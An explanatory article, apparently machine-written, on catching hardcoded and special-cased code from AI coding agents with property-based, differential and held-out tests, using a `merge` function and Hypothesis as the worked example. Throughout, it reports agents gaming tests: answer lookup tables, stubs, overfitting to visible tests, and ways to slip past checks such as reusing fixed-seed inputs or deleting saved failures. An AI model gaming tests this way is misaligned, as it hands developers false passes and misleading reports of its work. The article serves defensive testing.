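# Property-based and differential testing against hardcoded and special-cased code from AI coding agents

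## Hardcoded and special-cased code, and why example tests pass it

An AI coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a software project's files, run commands, and work through a programming task with little or no human help. Most teams judge its work by the project's test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and check the results. Sometimes an agent delivers code that passes every test without doing the job. The code may contain a table of the expected answers, or a few branches that run only for the inputs used in the tests. Property-based testing and differential testing can find such code. A property-based test runs a program on many random inputs and checks whether a general statement holds for each result. A differential test gives the same inputs to a second program and compares the outputs. Programmers used both against ordinary bugs long before coding agents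 existed. A third, simpler check is to run tests the agent has never seen.

A coding agent usually runs its tests in a loop. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, advises users to supply a check that passes or fails, such as a test suite. Claude then does the work, runs the check, reads the result and repeats until the check passes. A user can also install a script that runs the tests whenever the agent tries to stop and sends it back to work if any fail, though Claude Code lets the agent stop after the script has blocked it eight times in a row. The advice is sensible because the loop lets the agent work unattended, but the loop ends when the tests pass, regardless of how the code passes them. The agent can often open the test files too, and a failing test tends to print the expected answer. Tests that the agent can read or run while it works are its *visible tests*.

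### A function with three tests

Take a function `merge(intervals)`. A half-open interval [a, b) contains the integers from a up to but not including b, with a < b. The function takes a list of such intervals in any order and returns the shortest list, sorted by start, that covers exactly the same integers. Intervals that overlap or touch therefore become one, so [1, 3) and [3, 5) give [1, 5). A developer might write three tests for it:

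```python
assert merge([(1, 4), (2, 6)]) == [(1, 6)]                  # overlap
assert merge([(1, 3), (5, 8)]) == [(1, 3), (5, 8)]          # gap
assert merge([(6, 9), (1, 3), (2, 5)]) == [(1, 5), (6, 9)]  # mixed
```

Each of these is an *example test*, which runs the code on one fixed input and compares the result with one fixed expected output. The following program passes all three.

```python
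ANSWERS = {
    ((1, 4), (2, 6)): [(1, 6)],
    ((1, 3), (5, 8)): [(1, 3), (5, 8)],
    ((6, 9), (1, 3), (2, 5)): [(1, 5), (6, 9)],
}

def merge(intervals):
    return ANSWERS.get(tuple(intervals), intervals)
```

It never merges anything. Change the 6 in the first test to a 7 and it hands the two intervals back untouched.

Adding example tests only lengthens the table that a hardcoded program needs. Suppose a suite has k tests, with inputs x₁, …, xₖ and expected outputs y₁, …, yₖ. For any function g, define f(x) = yᵢ when x is one of the xᵢ, and f(x) = g(x) otherwise. Then f passes every test and behaves like g everywhere else. In the program above, g returns its input, but any other g would pass the same tests. Even with endpoints limited to between 0 and 10, there are 55 intervals, and so 169,456 lists of at most three of them. The three tests check three of those lists and leave the other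 169,453 unchecked.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same point using sets in *TESTJACK*. B(T) is the behaviour that the tests assert, and B(P) is the behaviour that the task description requires. In a well-formed task, B(T) is a subset of B(P), and a program that passes the tests is guaranteed to match the task only on B(T). Any fault in a passing program is therefore in behaviour that the task requires but the tests don't assert.

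Example tests have still served programmers well, because the programmer was trying to write a `merge` that works on any input. If the code sorts the list and then joins neighbours, three correct results are decent evidence that it handles other inputs correctly. That evidence is weaker when an agent edits the code until the tests pass, because the agent has used the tests to write the code as well as to check it.

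### Four false versions and an honest bug

The lookup table is one of four false versions of `merge` worth having at hand.

| Version | What it returns | Overlap | Gap | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | The stored answer for a tested input, otherwise its input | pass | pass | pass |
| Empty stub | An empty list, always | fail | fail | fail |
| Identity | Its input, unchanged | fail | pass | fail |
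| Span | One interval from the smallest start to the largest end (an empty list for an empty input) | pass | fail | fail |

Only the lookup table passes all three tests. The others need a weaker suite to pass, which a real project could plausibly have. For example, if the developer had tested only overlapping pairs, the span version would have passed too.

*Hardcoding* means storing expected outputs in the code instead of computing them. Its simplest form is a lookup table. *Special-casing* means adding branches that run only for particular inputs, usually those the tests use. Adding two `if` statements to the identity version, one for the overlap test and one for the mixed test, would make it special-cased code that passes the tests. A *stub* is a placeholder that returns a constant, an empty value or its input, so the empty and identity versions are both stubs. A *heuristic solution* computes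 the right answer for many inputs but does not solve the problem in general. The span version, for example, is correct whenever the intervals join into a single unbroken block.

Stubs can pass real tests. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild existing apps from generated specifications, describes a page test that checked only whether three fixed strings appeared somewhere on the page. The agent passed it by building a static page that contained those strings but had none of the original app's features for creating, editing and deleting records.

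An honest attempt sorts the intervals and walks along them. Whenever the next interval overlaps or touches the previous one, the program extends the previous one to the next one's end, when it should use the larger of the two ends. Given [1, 10) and [2, 3), it returns [1, 3) and loses seven integers. This program also passes all three tests, so the test report is the same for it and the lookup table.

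Yao and colleagues found real pairs of this sort among solutions that had passed a benchmark's official tests. One solution assigned a stepped slice of an array correctly except when the array was being assigned to itself, a case its author had overlooked. Another, which had to produce a compressed snapshot smaller than a given one, cut bytes off the end of a valid gzip file until it was short enough. No program could decompress the result, but the official test compared only lengths. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, similarly distinguishes wrong programs that pass because the tests happen to cover too little from those that pass because the agent exploited something in its environment.

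Both programs are wrong, so the distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to ship the code. It matters more afterward, because a reviewer can repair the buggy version with a call to `max`, while the lookup table has no merging logic to repair. The agent also delivered the table as a finished function, which is a reason to check everything else it delivered more carefully.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) show that agents can get the same test score while completing different amounts of the requested work. They asked two production agents to rebuild a data table from one web framework as a reusable library for another, and scored the result with 222 tests that drove a demo page. In the six runs where the agents could not run the tests, they delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve runs,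 the agents could run the tests but not read their source. They did run them in eleven of these, and each of the eleven scored 221 or 222. But in seven of those eleven, the demo page itself contained the code for some of the tested behaviour, and the matching part of the library was missing or never called.

Two runs both passed all 29 resizing tests. When the researchers replaced the library's resizing code with a function that does nothing, one run still passed all 29 and the other failed 12. None of this was hardcoding, since the behaviour was real but implemented in the wrong place. Eighteen runs are too few to give a rate, but the runs with lower scores were the ones with gaps a user could see.

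Reading the agent's work isn't a reliable way to tell the cases apart either. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) assembled 517 synthetic transcripts of coding sessions, about half of which contained some trick. The best model they tried, GPT-5.2, scored 63% on detection when it compared several transcripts and 45% when it judged each one alone.

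### How often agents fit code to visible tests

The largest count comes from *The Verification Horizon*. The Qwen Team ran an automated review over attempts by one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, at repair tasks drawn from GitHub. The review flagged "visible-test overfitting" in 30.00% of the runs. The label is much broader than lookup tables and covers any behaviour specialised to visible tests, fixture names, sample inputs, expected strings, local paths or conditions of the benchmark. The only worked example is a branch in a date library that checks whether a setting still has its default value. The agent added it because the tests set the default explicitly.

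Of the 30.00% of runs that were flagged, 51.62% passed the task's verifier (listed under "resolved"), compared with 59.99% of all runs. These figures imply that about 15% of all runs were both flagged and successful, and that about 64% of unflagged runs passed. Runs flagged for fitting to the visible tests therefore failed more often. Agents may resort to this on tasks they cannot otherwise solve, but the figures are not enough to tell.

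*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other AI agents, reports more blatant examples. In 14 of its 25 optimization runs, the builders fitted the agents they were building to the visible cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, used keywords to sort tasks into ready-made playbooks for the categories it could see. This raised the score by 59.4 points on the visible cases and lowered it by 15.1 points on the hidden ones. In another run, the builder had only two development cases and hardcoded both.

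A wrong program can also pass tests without having been fitted to them. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) reports a baseline in which 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed a set of machine-written tests (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The model had not revised its code against the machine-written tests, so many of these failures presumably reflect ordinary errors in the patches or weak tests.

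*Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) examines how a model's code changes when the model can see the tests. Five small models attempted the 148 difficult Python tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard under five different prompts. Some prompts included tests, and some of those also told the model not to use the tests to write the code. The share of tasks that a model solved at the first attempt changed as follows.

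| Prompt | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 15.5% | 24.4% |
| With all tests | 37.2% | 54.7% |
| With all tests and "do not use" | 37.8% | 56.8% |
| With about half the tests | 29.1% | 42.6% |
| With about half the tests and "do not use" | 27.0% | 40.5% |

The prohibition barely changed the scores, but it did change the code. Ministral-8B's code had differed from the version it wrote without tests by about 41 lines. With the prohibition, the difference fell to 18 lines, and the model's success rate did not change.

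The researchers then read the code for more than 30 of the tasks and found that the models most often used the tests to settle points that the description left open. For example, one description mentioned "a given URL or local file", and the models all switched from ordinary file paths to `file://` addresses once they saw the tests, which is arguably a proper use of tests. In rarer cases, which the researchers call test hard coding, a model copied a fragment of a test into its program. One task required an error when data was missing, but a model that saw the full suite copied an empty dictionary from one of the tests as its default value, so the program never raised the error. On another task, Phi-4 wrote one flat block instead of four small functions once it could see the tests. The models changed almost nothing on easy tasks.

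The code was scored with the same tests that appeared in the prompt, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from better understanding and how much from overfitting. Ben Sghaier and colleagues say they did not observe overfitting to weak test suites. They also tested only small models, using single prompts without an agent loop. The results support a narrower finding, that models use visible tests to write the code and that telling them not to has little effect.

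The usual remedy is to prompt the model not to hardcode values. In *Prompting best practices*, which covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude "can sometimes focus too heavily on making tests pass". It suggests a prompt that asks for code correct on all valid inputs, forbids hardcoded values and invites the model to report a test that is wrong. Anthropic gave much the same warning in its guide to the earlier Claude 4 models. Such a prompt is easy to add and may well help, but developers can't tell from the visible tests whether it did.

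### Terms for the other checks

Every test needs an *oracle*, a way to decide whether an output is correct. In an example test, the oracle is the expected output written next to the input, and an agent can copy it.

A *property* is a statement, written as executable code, that must hold for every valid input. One property of `merge` is that an integer lies in some output interval exactly when it lies in some input interval. This property contains no list of expected outputs that code could store in a table. A *generator* produces random valid inputs, and when one of them breaks the property, *shrinking* automatically reduces it to a smaller input that still fails. A *metamorphic property* relates the outputs for two related inputs. For example, shuffling the input list must not change what `merge` returns.

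A *differential test* gives two implementations the same inputs and reports any difference in their outputs. One of the two is the *reference implementation*, which the tester trusts or which was at least written independently. For `merge`, it could be a slow program that marks every covered integer on a number line and returns the unbroken runs.

*Held-out tests* check the same requirements as the visible tests, but the agent never sees them, and the tester runs them after the agent has finished. They can be ordinary example tests. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, the visible tests for a database exercise SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them in single queries. Every model could pass the whole visible suite on every task, so the useful measure was the difference between the visible and held-out pass rates.

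## How a randomized property test runs

Hypothesis is an open-source Python library for property-based testing. Its tests sit next to the project's other tests and run under the same command.

### A property test for `merge`

The following test tries `merge` on lists of intervals with endpoints between 0 and 10.

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@st.composite
def interval(draw):
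    a = draw(st.integers(0, 9))
    return a, draw(st.integers(a + 1, 10))

def covered(xs):
    return {n for a, b in xs for n in range(a, b)}

@given(st.lists(interval()))
def test_merge(xs):
    out = merge(list(xs))
    assert covered(out) == covered(xs)
    assert all(b < c for (_, b), (c, _) in zip(out, out[1:]))
```

`interval` is a generator, which Hypothesis calls a *strategy*. It picks a start `a` from 0 to 9 and then an end from `a + 1` to 10, so it cannot produce an invalid interval. `st.lists(interval())` makes lists of these intervals. The `@given` line wraps `test_merge` in a function without arguments, which pytest, a common Python test runner, can run like any other test.

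The first assertion requires the output to cover the same integers as the input. The second requires each output interval to end before the next one starts, so the output must be in order and no two intervals may overlap or touch. The lookup table from the previous section returns most lists unchanged, and an unchanged list covers the right integers, so the table always satisfies the first assertion and only the second can fail.

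The test calls `merge` on a copy of the list. If it used the original, a version of `merge` that emptied its argument and returned it would pass, because both assertions would check an empty list.

### From the first draw to a failure

Hypothesis first runs any inputs the developer has attached to the test, then replays failures saved from earlier runs, and then generates new inputs. A new test has no saved failures, and this one has no attached inputs, so Hypothesis starts by generating them.

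Hypothesis builds a list by making a series of small random choices, which its *Glossary* calls a *choice sequence*. For example, the list [2, 42] comes from the sequence [True, 2, True, 42, False], where True adds another element and False ends the list. Similarly, the list of pairs [(6, 9), (2, 7)] would come from [True, 6, 9, True, 2, 7, False].

The choices are random but far from uniform. In *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines*, Keefer (2026) describes a test asserting that a list of arbitrary integers never contains three equal neighbours. Uniform draws from a large range would almost never produce a counterexample. Hypothesis does find one, and Keefer lists deliberately repeating values among its generation tricks. According to Hypothesis' *Changelog*, the library has also collected constants from the program's source code since April 2025 and sometimes uses them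 as inputs. The test inputs can therefore include a number that triggers a special-cased branch, though how often random inputs reach such a branch has to be calculated separately.

After generating an input, Hypothesis calls `test_merge`, which calls `merge` and checks the two assertions. In one possible run against the lookup table, the table returns every generated list unchanged.

| Stage | Input | Outcome |
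|---|---|---|
| Generating | `[]` | pass |
| Generating | `[(3, 8)]` | pass |
| Generating | `[(0, 2), (5, 6)]` | pass |
| Generating | `[(6, 9), (2, 7), (4, 5)]` | fail |
| Shrinking | `[(6, 9), (2, 7)]` | fail, so keep it |
| Shrinking | `[(6, 9)]` | pass, so discard it |
| Shrinking | `[(0, 1), (2, 7)]` | pass, so discard it |
| Shrinking | `[(0, 1), (0, 7)]` | fail, so keep it |
| Shrinking | `[(0, 1), (0, 1)]` | fail, so keep it |

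The early passes are correct because an empty list, a single interval, and a sorted list with gaps between its intervals all need no merging, so the code should return the input. The table soon fails on longer lists, though. The 55 possible intervals make 3,025 ordered pairs. The table is right on the 330 pairs in which the first interval ends before the second begins, and on the one overlapping pair whose answer it stores. It is wrong on the other 2,694 pairs, or 89%.

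If no input fails, the test passes after 100 inputs by default. Hypothesis' *API Reference* calls the setting for this limit `max_examples`. Hypothesis' developers chose 100 for tests that run many times a day. For a one-off check, they consider tens of thousands of inputs reasonable, and they have seen Hypothesis find new bugs in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, after several million.

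### Shrinking the input

The first list that fails is usually hard to read because it may hold a dozen intervals, of which only two matter. Hypothesis therefore tries simpler variants and keeps only those that still fail the test. A shorter choice sequence counts as simpler, and among sequences of equal length, so does one with smaller values. The lookup table passes on every list with fewer than two intervals, so the search should end at [(0, 1), (0, 1)], the simplest list of two.

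Hypothesis publishes the complete output for another small test, which asserts that x + y equals y + x for floating-point numbers. The test fails on the sixteenth input, x = -10.0 and y = nan, the "not a number" value that does not equal even itself. Hypothesis then tries 10.0 and 0.0 for x, and the test still fails. It also tries replacing nan with 0.0, infinity and minus infinity, but the test passes each time. The final report therefore gives x = 0.0 and y = nan.

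Hypothesis shrinks an input by editing the sequence of choices that produced it and running the generator again, so the end of each interval still comes from the range above its start. A tool that edited the finished list could turn (4, 7) into (4, 0), which is not an interval, and then report a failure that no valid input to `merge` can cause. Antithesis, a software-testing company that employs two of Hypothesis's maintainers, calls Hypothesis's approach "internal shrinking" and lists invalid test cases among the problems in other libraries that it avoids.

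After Hypothesis finds a minimal failing input, it may run a few more experiments to see which parts of the input matter to the failure. If a test divides x by y and fails at x = 0 and y = 0, the report can mark x with a comment that the test would also fail with any other generated value. Hypothesis also reruns the minimal input to check that the failure is repeatable.

### What the report gives a developer or an agent

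For the lookup table, the report ends with something like this:

```
Failing test case: test_merge(
    xs=[(0, 1), (0, 1)],
)
```

A developer can check this by hand. Both intervals contain only the integer 0, so the answer must be [(0, 1)]. `merge` returned two intervals instead, so it doesn't merge even identical intervals.

The honest but buggy version always takes the later interval's end. Its simplest failing input is [(0, 3), (1, 2)], for which it returns [(0, 2)] and loses the integer 2. This output shows the mistake, since the merged interval ends at 2, where the inner interval ends, instead of at 3. The two programs had identical results on the three example tests, but their shrunk failures differ.

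The failing input for a real bug can shrink to a single character. Antithesis describes a test of `heck`, a Rust library that changes the case of text. The test checks that putting a string into title case twice gives the same result as doing it once. It fails on "ß", which becomes "SS" the first time and "Ss" the second.

A short failing input should help a coding agent for the same reasons. It takes up one line of context, the agent can trace the code on it step by step, and it contains little that could mislead. Keefer, who works at Antithesis, argues that shrinking is even more useful now that developers can feed the result to a language model. This is plausible, but Keefer doesn't measure it.

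The report also gives an agent less to copy than a failing example test does, because it contains an input but no expected output. To keep its lookup table, an agent would have to work out that [(0, 1), (0, 1)] should give [(0, 1)] and add a row. The next run would fail on another list, perhaps [(0, 1), (0, 2)]. Covering just the pairs would take 2,694 new rows, which is much more work than writing a loop that merges intervals.

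### Replaying past failures

Hypothesis saves failing inputs in a local database, by default in the project's `.hypothesis` folder. The next run tries them before generating new inputs. If one still fails, Hypothesis goes directly to shrinking, so a developer who reruns the test partway through a fix sees the same failure without waiting for random generation to find it again. If the saved inputs now pass, Hypothesis generates new ones.

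The database is only a cache. In Hypothesis' *Replaying failed tests*, the developers warn that an upgrade of the library or an edit to the test can invalidate its entries. To run an input every time, a developer writes it above the test:

```python
@example([(0, 1), (0, 1)])
```

Hypothesis first runs any explicit examples written into the test, and it doesn't shrink them. These examples are useful for checking that a fixed bug hasn't returned. But because they are visible and don't change, an agent can hardcode answers for them as easily as it can for an ordinary example test. The random inputs that Hypothesis runs afterward protect against this.

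### Preconditions and rejected inputs

The generator above builds only valid intervals, but a developer could instead draw both endpoints freely from 0 to 10 and reject invalid lists inside the test with `assume(all(a < b for a, b in xs))`, which sets a *precondition*. When the condition is false, Hypothesis discards the input without reporting a failure, tries another, and doesn't count the discarded one towards the 100.

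Rejecting invalid inputs leaves mostly short lists. Of the 121 pairs of endpoints, 55 are valid intervals, so a list of three freely drawn intervals is valid about 9% of the time and a list of six less than 1%. The lookup table gets empty and single-interval lists right, so the rejections weaken the test even though it still reports 100 valid inputs.

Hypothesis warns when a test rejects too many inputs. Until January 2026 it also stopped once the number of attempts reached ten times `max_examples`. It now stops only when there is 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs would pass the precondition. A developer can attach the condition to the interval generator with `.filter`, which avoids the bias towards short lists because it retries one interval at a time. Building valid intervals directly avoids rejection altogether.

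A precondition can also exclude the inputs that would fail. If `assume` accepts only sorted lists with gaps between the intervals, the lookup table passes no matter how many inputs the test tries, because returning the input unchanged is correct for all of them.

### Fixed seeds and short lists

Code is hard to fit to random inputs because the programmer doesn't know them in advance, but two common test settings make those inputs predictable.

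A random generator computes all its choices from a number called the *seed*, so a fixed seed always gives the same inputs. Many teams run their tests on a continuous integration (CI) server, which repeats them after every change to the code. When Hypothesis detects such a server, it derives the seed from the test function itself and switches off the database. Every run then uses the same inputs until someone updates Hypothesis, Python or the test. This default makes sense because a developer's change shouldn't fail over an unrelated random input.

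An agent that can run the test can still see those inputs, though, because Hypothesis can print every input it tries, and `merge` itself could write its arguments to a file. A table with about a hundred rows would then pass on every run, just as a table with three rows passed the three example tests. Whoever checks the agent's work can override the fixed seed and get new inputs by running pytest with `--hypothesis-seed` and a number the agent has not seen. Hypothesis's developers suggest a similar split for ordinary projects, with quick, repeatable tests on each change and longer random runs at night.

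The other choice is a generator that draws from a short list. Suppose the generator picks one of the three inputs in the original example tests:

```python
@given(st.sampled_from([
    [(1, 4), (2, 6)],
    [(1, 3), (5, 8)],
    [(6, 9), (1, 3), (2, 5)],
]))
```

The test can draw only three inputs, and the lookup table has the answer to each. It still looks like a property test because it has `@given` and two general assertions. Hypothesis may stop after three calls, because it tries to detect when it has run out of inputs. In the documentation's example, a test on integers from 0 to 19 runs 20 times instead of 100.

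A less blatant generator can also be useless. With `st.lists(interval(), max_size=1)` there are 56 possible lists, one empty and 55 with a single interval, and the lookup table handles them all correctly. The Hypothesis project reports that AI models tend to cap the length of lists for no reason, and that telling them not to has not fully stopped this. A reviewer who reads only the assertions would miss such a cap.

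### Tests that generate sequences of calls

`merge` is easy to test because it takes an input, returns an output and keeps no state. Much software does keep state between calls. For example, an agent might write a booking calendar with the methods `add`, `remove` and `is_free`, but leave `remove` as a stub that does nothing. No single call reveals the stub, because the fault shows only after a test adds a booking, removes it and then calls `is_free`.

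*Stateful* tests generate such sequences. The developer writes one *rule* for each kind of call, and Hypothesis selects which rules to run, in what order and with what values. By default, it tries up to 100 sequences of up to 50 steps each. A rule can have a precondition, which Hypothesis checks before choosing the rule. The developer can also define an *invariant*, a property that Hypothesis checks after every step. For the calendar, a good invariant is that the booked hours match a plain set of hours that the test maintains separately. When a sequence fails, Hypothesis shrinks both the sequence and its values. For the stub, the failing sequence should shrink to adding (0, 1), removing (0, 1) and finding hour 0 still booked.

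The worked example in Hypothesis' *Stateful tests* checks the library's failure database against an ordinary Python dictionary. It has rules that save a value under a key, delete a value, and compare the two stores. If the delete rule doesn't remove the value from the dictionary, Hypothesis shrinks the failure to five calls that create a key, create a value, save it, delete it, and compare the stores. It prints these calls as a short Python program that the developer can paste into a test.

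A random deletion is no use if its key hasn't been saved. The test in that example therefore keeps earlier keys and values in *bundles* that later rules can draw from, so it often saves and deletes the same key. A calendar test needs something similar for `remove` to hit existing bookings. For an app that manages records, a sequence as simple as "create a record, then look for it" would have exposed the static page that passed its test in *Rebuild Dossier*.

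### QuickCheck, Hypothesis and Hegel

Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced this style of testing in 2000 with QuickCheck, a Haskell library. David MacIver's Hypothesis began as little more than a Python port of QuickCheck, but diverged from it as he changed what users found annoying. MacIver (2015) pointed out in *Changes to the Hypothesis example database* that the failure database was an early difference. Stateful testing followed a few months later. MacIver had once thought his version of it revolutionary, but conceded in *Notes on the implementation of Hypothesis stateful testing* (2015) that Erlang programmers had been doing much the same for some time. He and his co-developers published a paper on Hypothesis in 2019, and Antithesis now calls it the most widely used library of its kind.

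MacIver later joined Antithesis, which in 2026 released Hegel, a family of libraries that bring Hypothesis's generators and shrinking to other languages. The first, for Rust, ran Hypothesis in the background, so its users had to install Python. Hegel's OCaml version instead runs a native engine inside the program under test. According to meganemura (2026), who wrote an unofficial Ruby version, the Rust, Go, TypeScript, Java and C++ versions now use the same engine. Hegel for Rust was still in beta in July 2026, and its developers warned that new releases might break existing tests.

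## The chance that random inputs reach a fault

A random test exposes a faulty program only if at least one input makes the program behave incorrectly in a way that the assertions detect. Let p be the probability that a generated input does this. If the test generates N independent inputs, all of them miss the fault with probability (1 − p)^N, so the test exposes the program with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

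| Program | p | Chance of exposure in 100 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with a useless fallback | 89% | practically certain | 2 |
| Heuristic wrong on 5% of inputs | 5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| Heuristic wrong on 0.1% of inputs | 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| Correct code with a wrong branch on a single 32-bit value | 1 in 4.3 billion | about 2 in 100 million | about 13 billion |

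The 89% is the lookup table's error rate on random pairs of intervals. At a thousand per second, the 13 billion inputs in the last row would take about five months to run.

Code that is right only on the tested inputs is therefore easy to expose, because almost any other input reveals the fault. The other false versions of `merge` are nearly as easy to expose. The empty stub is wrong on every pair. The span version is wrong on the 660 pairs (22%) that have a gap between them. The honest but buggy version is also wrong on 660 pairs, where one interval lies strictly inside the other. Ten random pairs would expose each of the last two versions about 91% of the time.

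Mostly correct code with one rarely reached faulty branch is much harder to expose, and it can arise without any cheating. Yao and colleagues describe a cookie store for a Python web library that one agent built from a written specification. The specification allowed cookies marked as secure to be sent only over HTTPS, but the agent's code also sent them to `wss` addresses, which are used for encrypted WebSocket connections. The code had passed the official tests. A generator that produced only `http` and `https` addresses would never find the mistake.

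### The same fault under different generators

The probability p depends on the input generator as well as the code. For example, a version of `merge` might join overlapping intervals but leave touching ones separate, so that [1, 3) and [3, 5) come back unchanged. With n possible endpoints there are C(n, 2)² ordered pairs of intervals, and 2 × C(n, 3) of them touch. If every pair is equally likely, the chance of exposing this bug falls roughly in proportion to 1/n as n grows.

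| Endpoints | Pairs that touch | Chance of exposure in 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10.9% | over 99.99% |
| 0 to 25 | 4.9% | 99.4% |
| 0 to 1,000 | 0.13% | 12% |
| Any 32-bit integer | about 3 in 10 billion | about 3 in 100 million |

A developer might choose the wide range because it looks more thorough, and would then probably miss the bug. But the narrow range can't reach a branch that runs only for intervals longer than 10. The assertion also affects p. If the property test had compared neighbouring intervals with `b <= c` instead of `b < c`, p would be zero for every range, because the unjoined intervals still cover the right integers.

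The number of inputs matters most for heuristics with moderate error rates. A heuristic that is wrong on 10% of inputs passes ten fresh tests about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), which helps explain why some heuristic solutions pass held-out tests. It would pass a hundred random inputs about 0.003% of the time. A developer who writes example tests has to work out every expected output, which keeps the number of tests small. A property needs no expected outputs, so extra inputs require only more computing time.

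### What a clean run shows

If code passes all 100 random inputs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate p is about 3%, because code that fails on 3% of inputs would pass all 100 slightly less than 5% of the time. The exact bound, 2.95%, solves (1 − p)^100 = 0.05. Ray and Thakkar (2026) explain in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that the bound is close to 3/N for any large number of inputs N. They calculate that certifying a failure rate of at most one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion runs without a failure.

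The chance that the code is that good also depends on how often the agent writes faulty code, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Suppose half of an agent's functions are correct and the other half are wrong on 1% of inputs. About 37% of the faulty functions will pass a test of a hundred random inputs, so about 27% of all the functions that pass are faulty.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn from the generator's distribution. A hundred passing tests with endpoints from 0 to 10 give almost no evidence about how `merge` will handle timestamps in production. *STADS* (2018), a statistical framework for fuzzing (testing a program with large numbers of generated inputs), notes that earlier researchers had discussed this mismatch between a fuzzer's inputs and typical ones. It estimates the remaining risk using the chance that the next input will discover something new. If a generator is still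 reaching new branches after a thousand inputs, the lack of failures so far justifies little confidence.

Agents run tests repeatedly, which gives a faulty program more chances to pass. A program that is wrong on 3% of inputs passes a test of 100 random inputs about 4.8% of the time. If an agent reran that test twenty times with new inputs, it would have a 62% chance of at least one clean run without fixing anything. Hypothesis makes this difficult by saving failures and replaying them, but an agent that can delete the saved failures can get around it. On CI servers, Hypothesis uses a fixed seed, so thirty nightly runs test the same 100 inputs each time.

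The formula assumes independent draws, but Hypothesis generates certain values more often and avoids repeating inputs. Until November 2024, it also limited the size of at least the first ten inputs, so a test with `max_examples=10` tried only small ones. The formula and the 3% bound are therefore guides to how many inputs a test needs, not guarantees.

Measured results have roughly the shape that the formula predicts when some faults are much rarer than others. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests formal specifications written by language models, plots the chance of catching a faulty specification against the number of tests. For most kinds of fault, the first 25 to 50 or so tests catch nearly all the faulty specifications, and the curve is almost flat after that. The plot makes small numbers of tests look more effective than they are, because it includes only specifications that fail the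 full suite and so leaves out any whose fault is too rare for the full suite to catch.

Furia, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing*, found a similar slowdown in ordinary library code. A poly-logarithmic curve fitted their results best, so the number of faults found grows like a power of the logarithm of the number of tests, and each new fault takes more tests than the one before. They asked for confirmation on other code, but running more tests is clearly an inefficient way to find rare faults.

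### Boundary values and repeated values

Raising p, the chance that a random input reaches the fault, usually takes less effort than running more tests. In an example from the textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a better-targeted test raises a bug's failure rate from 1% to 30%, which reduces the number of runs needed for 99% confidence from 458 to 13.

The simplest way to raise p, the chance that a random input exposes the bug, is to generate the values on which programs tend to fail. For the touching-interval bug, the developer could have the second interval start exactly where the first one ends in one out of every twenty draws. Even with endpoints up to 1,000, p would then be at least 5%, and a hundred inputs would expose the bug 99.4% of the time instead of 12%.

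Hypothesis does some of this automatically. It repeats values within a list, and since March 2025 it has also repeated whole branches of tree-shaped inputs more often. That month it also began drawing some text from a list of troublesome strings, including emojis, right-to-left text, and words such as "None" and "Infinity" that a program might mistake for special values. Since January 2026 it has generated powers of two more often, which should help expose code that fails at the limits of a number format.

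These values reach faults that many programs share, including mistakes with empty lists, equal elements, ties and overflow. They do not help reach an arbitrary special case, such as a branch an agent added for customer number 48,213, because that number is neither a boundary nor on a list of known troublesome inputs.

### Literals from the source code

Hypothesis collects constants from the program's source code, where 48,213 appears, and can use them as inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that one generated integer in twenty comes from those constants and that the program contains ten of them. Each draw then has a 1 in 200 chance of being a particular constant. A hundred inputs would have about a 39% chance of reaching a branch that depends on that constant, compared with about 2 in 100 million for uniform 32-bit draws.

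The advantage shrinks when a branch needs several values at once. To reach a branch that runs only on [(1, 4), (2, 6)], the generator must produce all four numbers in the right places. If each has a one in 200 chance, that happens in about 6 of every 10 billion draws. A narrow range works much better here, since endpoints from 0 to 10 allow only 3,025 lists of two intervals.

Searching the code for constants to use as inputs also fails when the constant differs from the input that triggers the branch. In `if x * x == 1522756`, the constant is 1522756, but the input that triggers the branch is 1234. A condition on a hash of the input makes the triggering value even harder to find, and a program that loads its special cases from a data file may contain no useful constants. Even a useful constant won't be tried if the generator's limits exclude it.

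To save time, Hypothesis has since June 2025 ignored constants in large files and in files with many constants. A long table of hardcoded answers could therefore make it skip every constant in that file. Ordinary random inputs easily expose the table itself, but a rare special case elsewhere in the file would be harder to find.

### Small changes to the inputs in the visible tests

When an agent special-cases code, it usually does so for the inputs in the visible tests, so a tester can make small changes to those inputs. The overlap test for `merge` uses [(1, 4), (2, 6)]. Raising or lowering one endpoint by 1 gives eight new lists, and the lookup table is wrong on all of them.

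The span version passes on the same eight lists, because the intervals still overlap and one big interval is still the right answer. The eight variants of the gap test all keep the gap, so the span version fails every time, but the lookup table returns the right answer every time. The tester should therefore vary every visible test instead of only one. Perturbation works when the code is wrong close to a tested input. It can't find a heuristic that is correct near all the tests and wrong further away, and it is unlikely to find a wrong branch on a value that no test comes close to.

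Yao and colleagues built TestJack to recheck solutions that had passed a benchmark's tests. An AI agent performs the audit, and perturbation is one of its steps. The agent first makes three copies of the project: one with the submitted patch, one with the benchmark's reference solution and one with neither. It lists the task's requirements and notes which ones the official tests check. It also identifies the lines of the patch that those tests never run.

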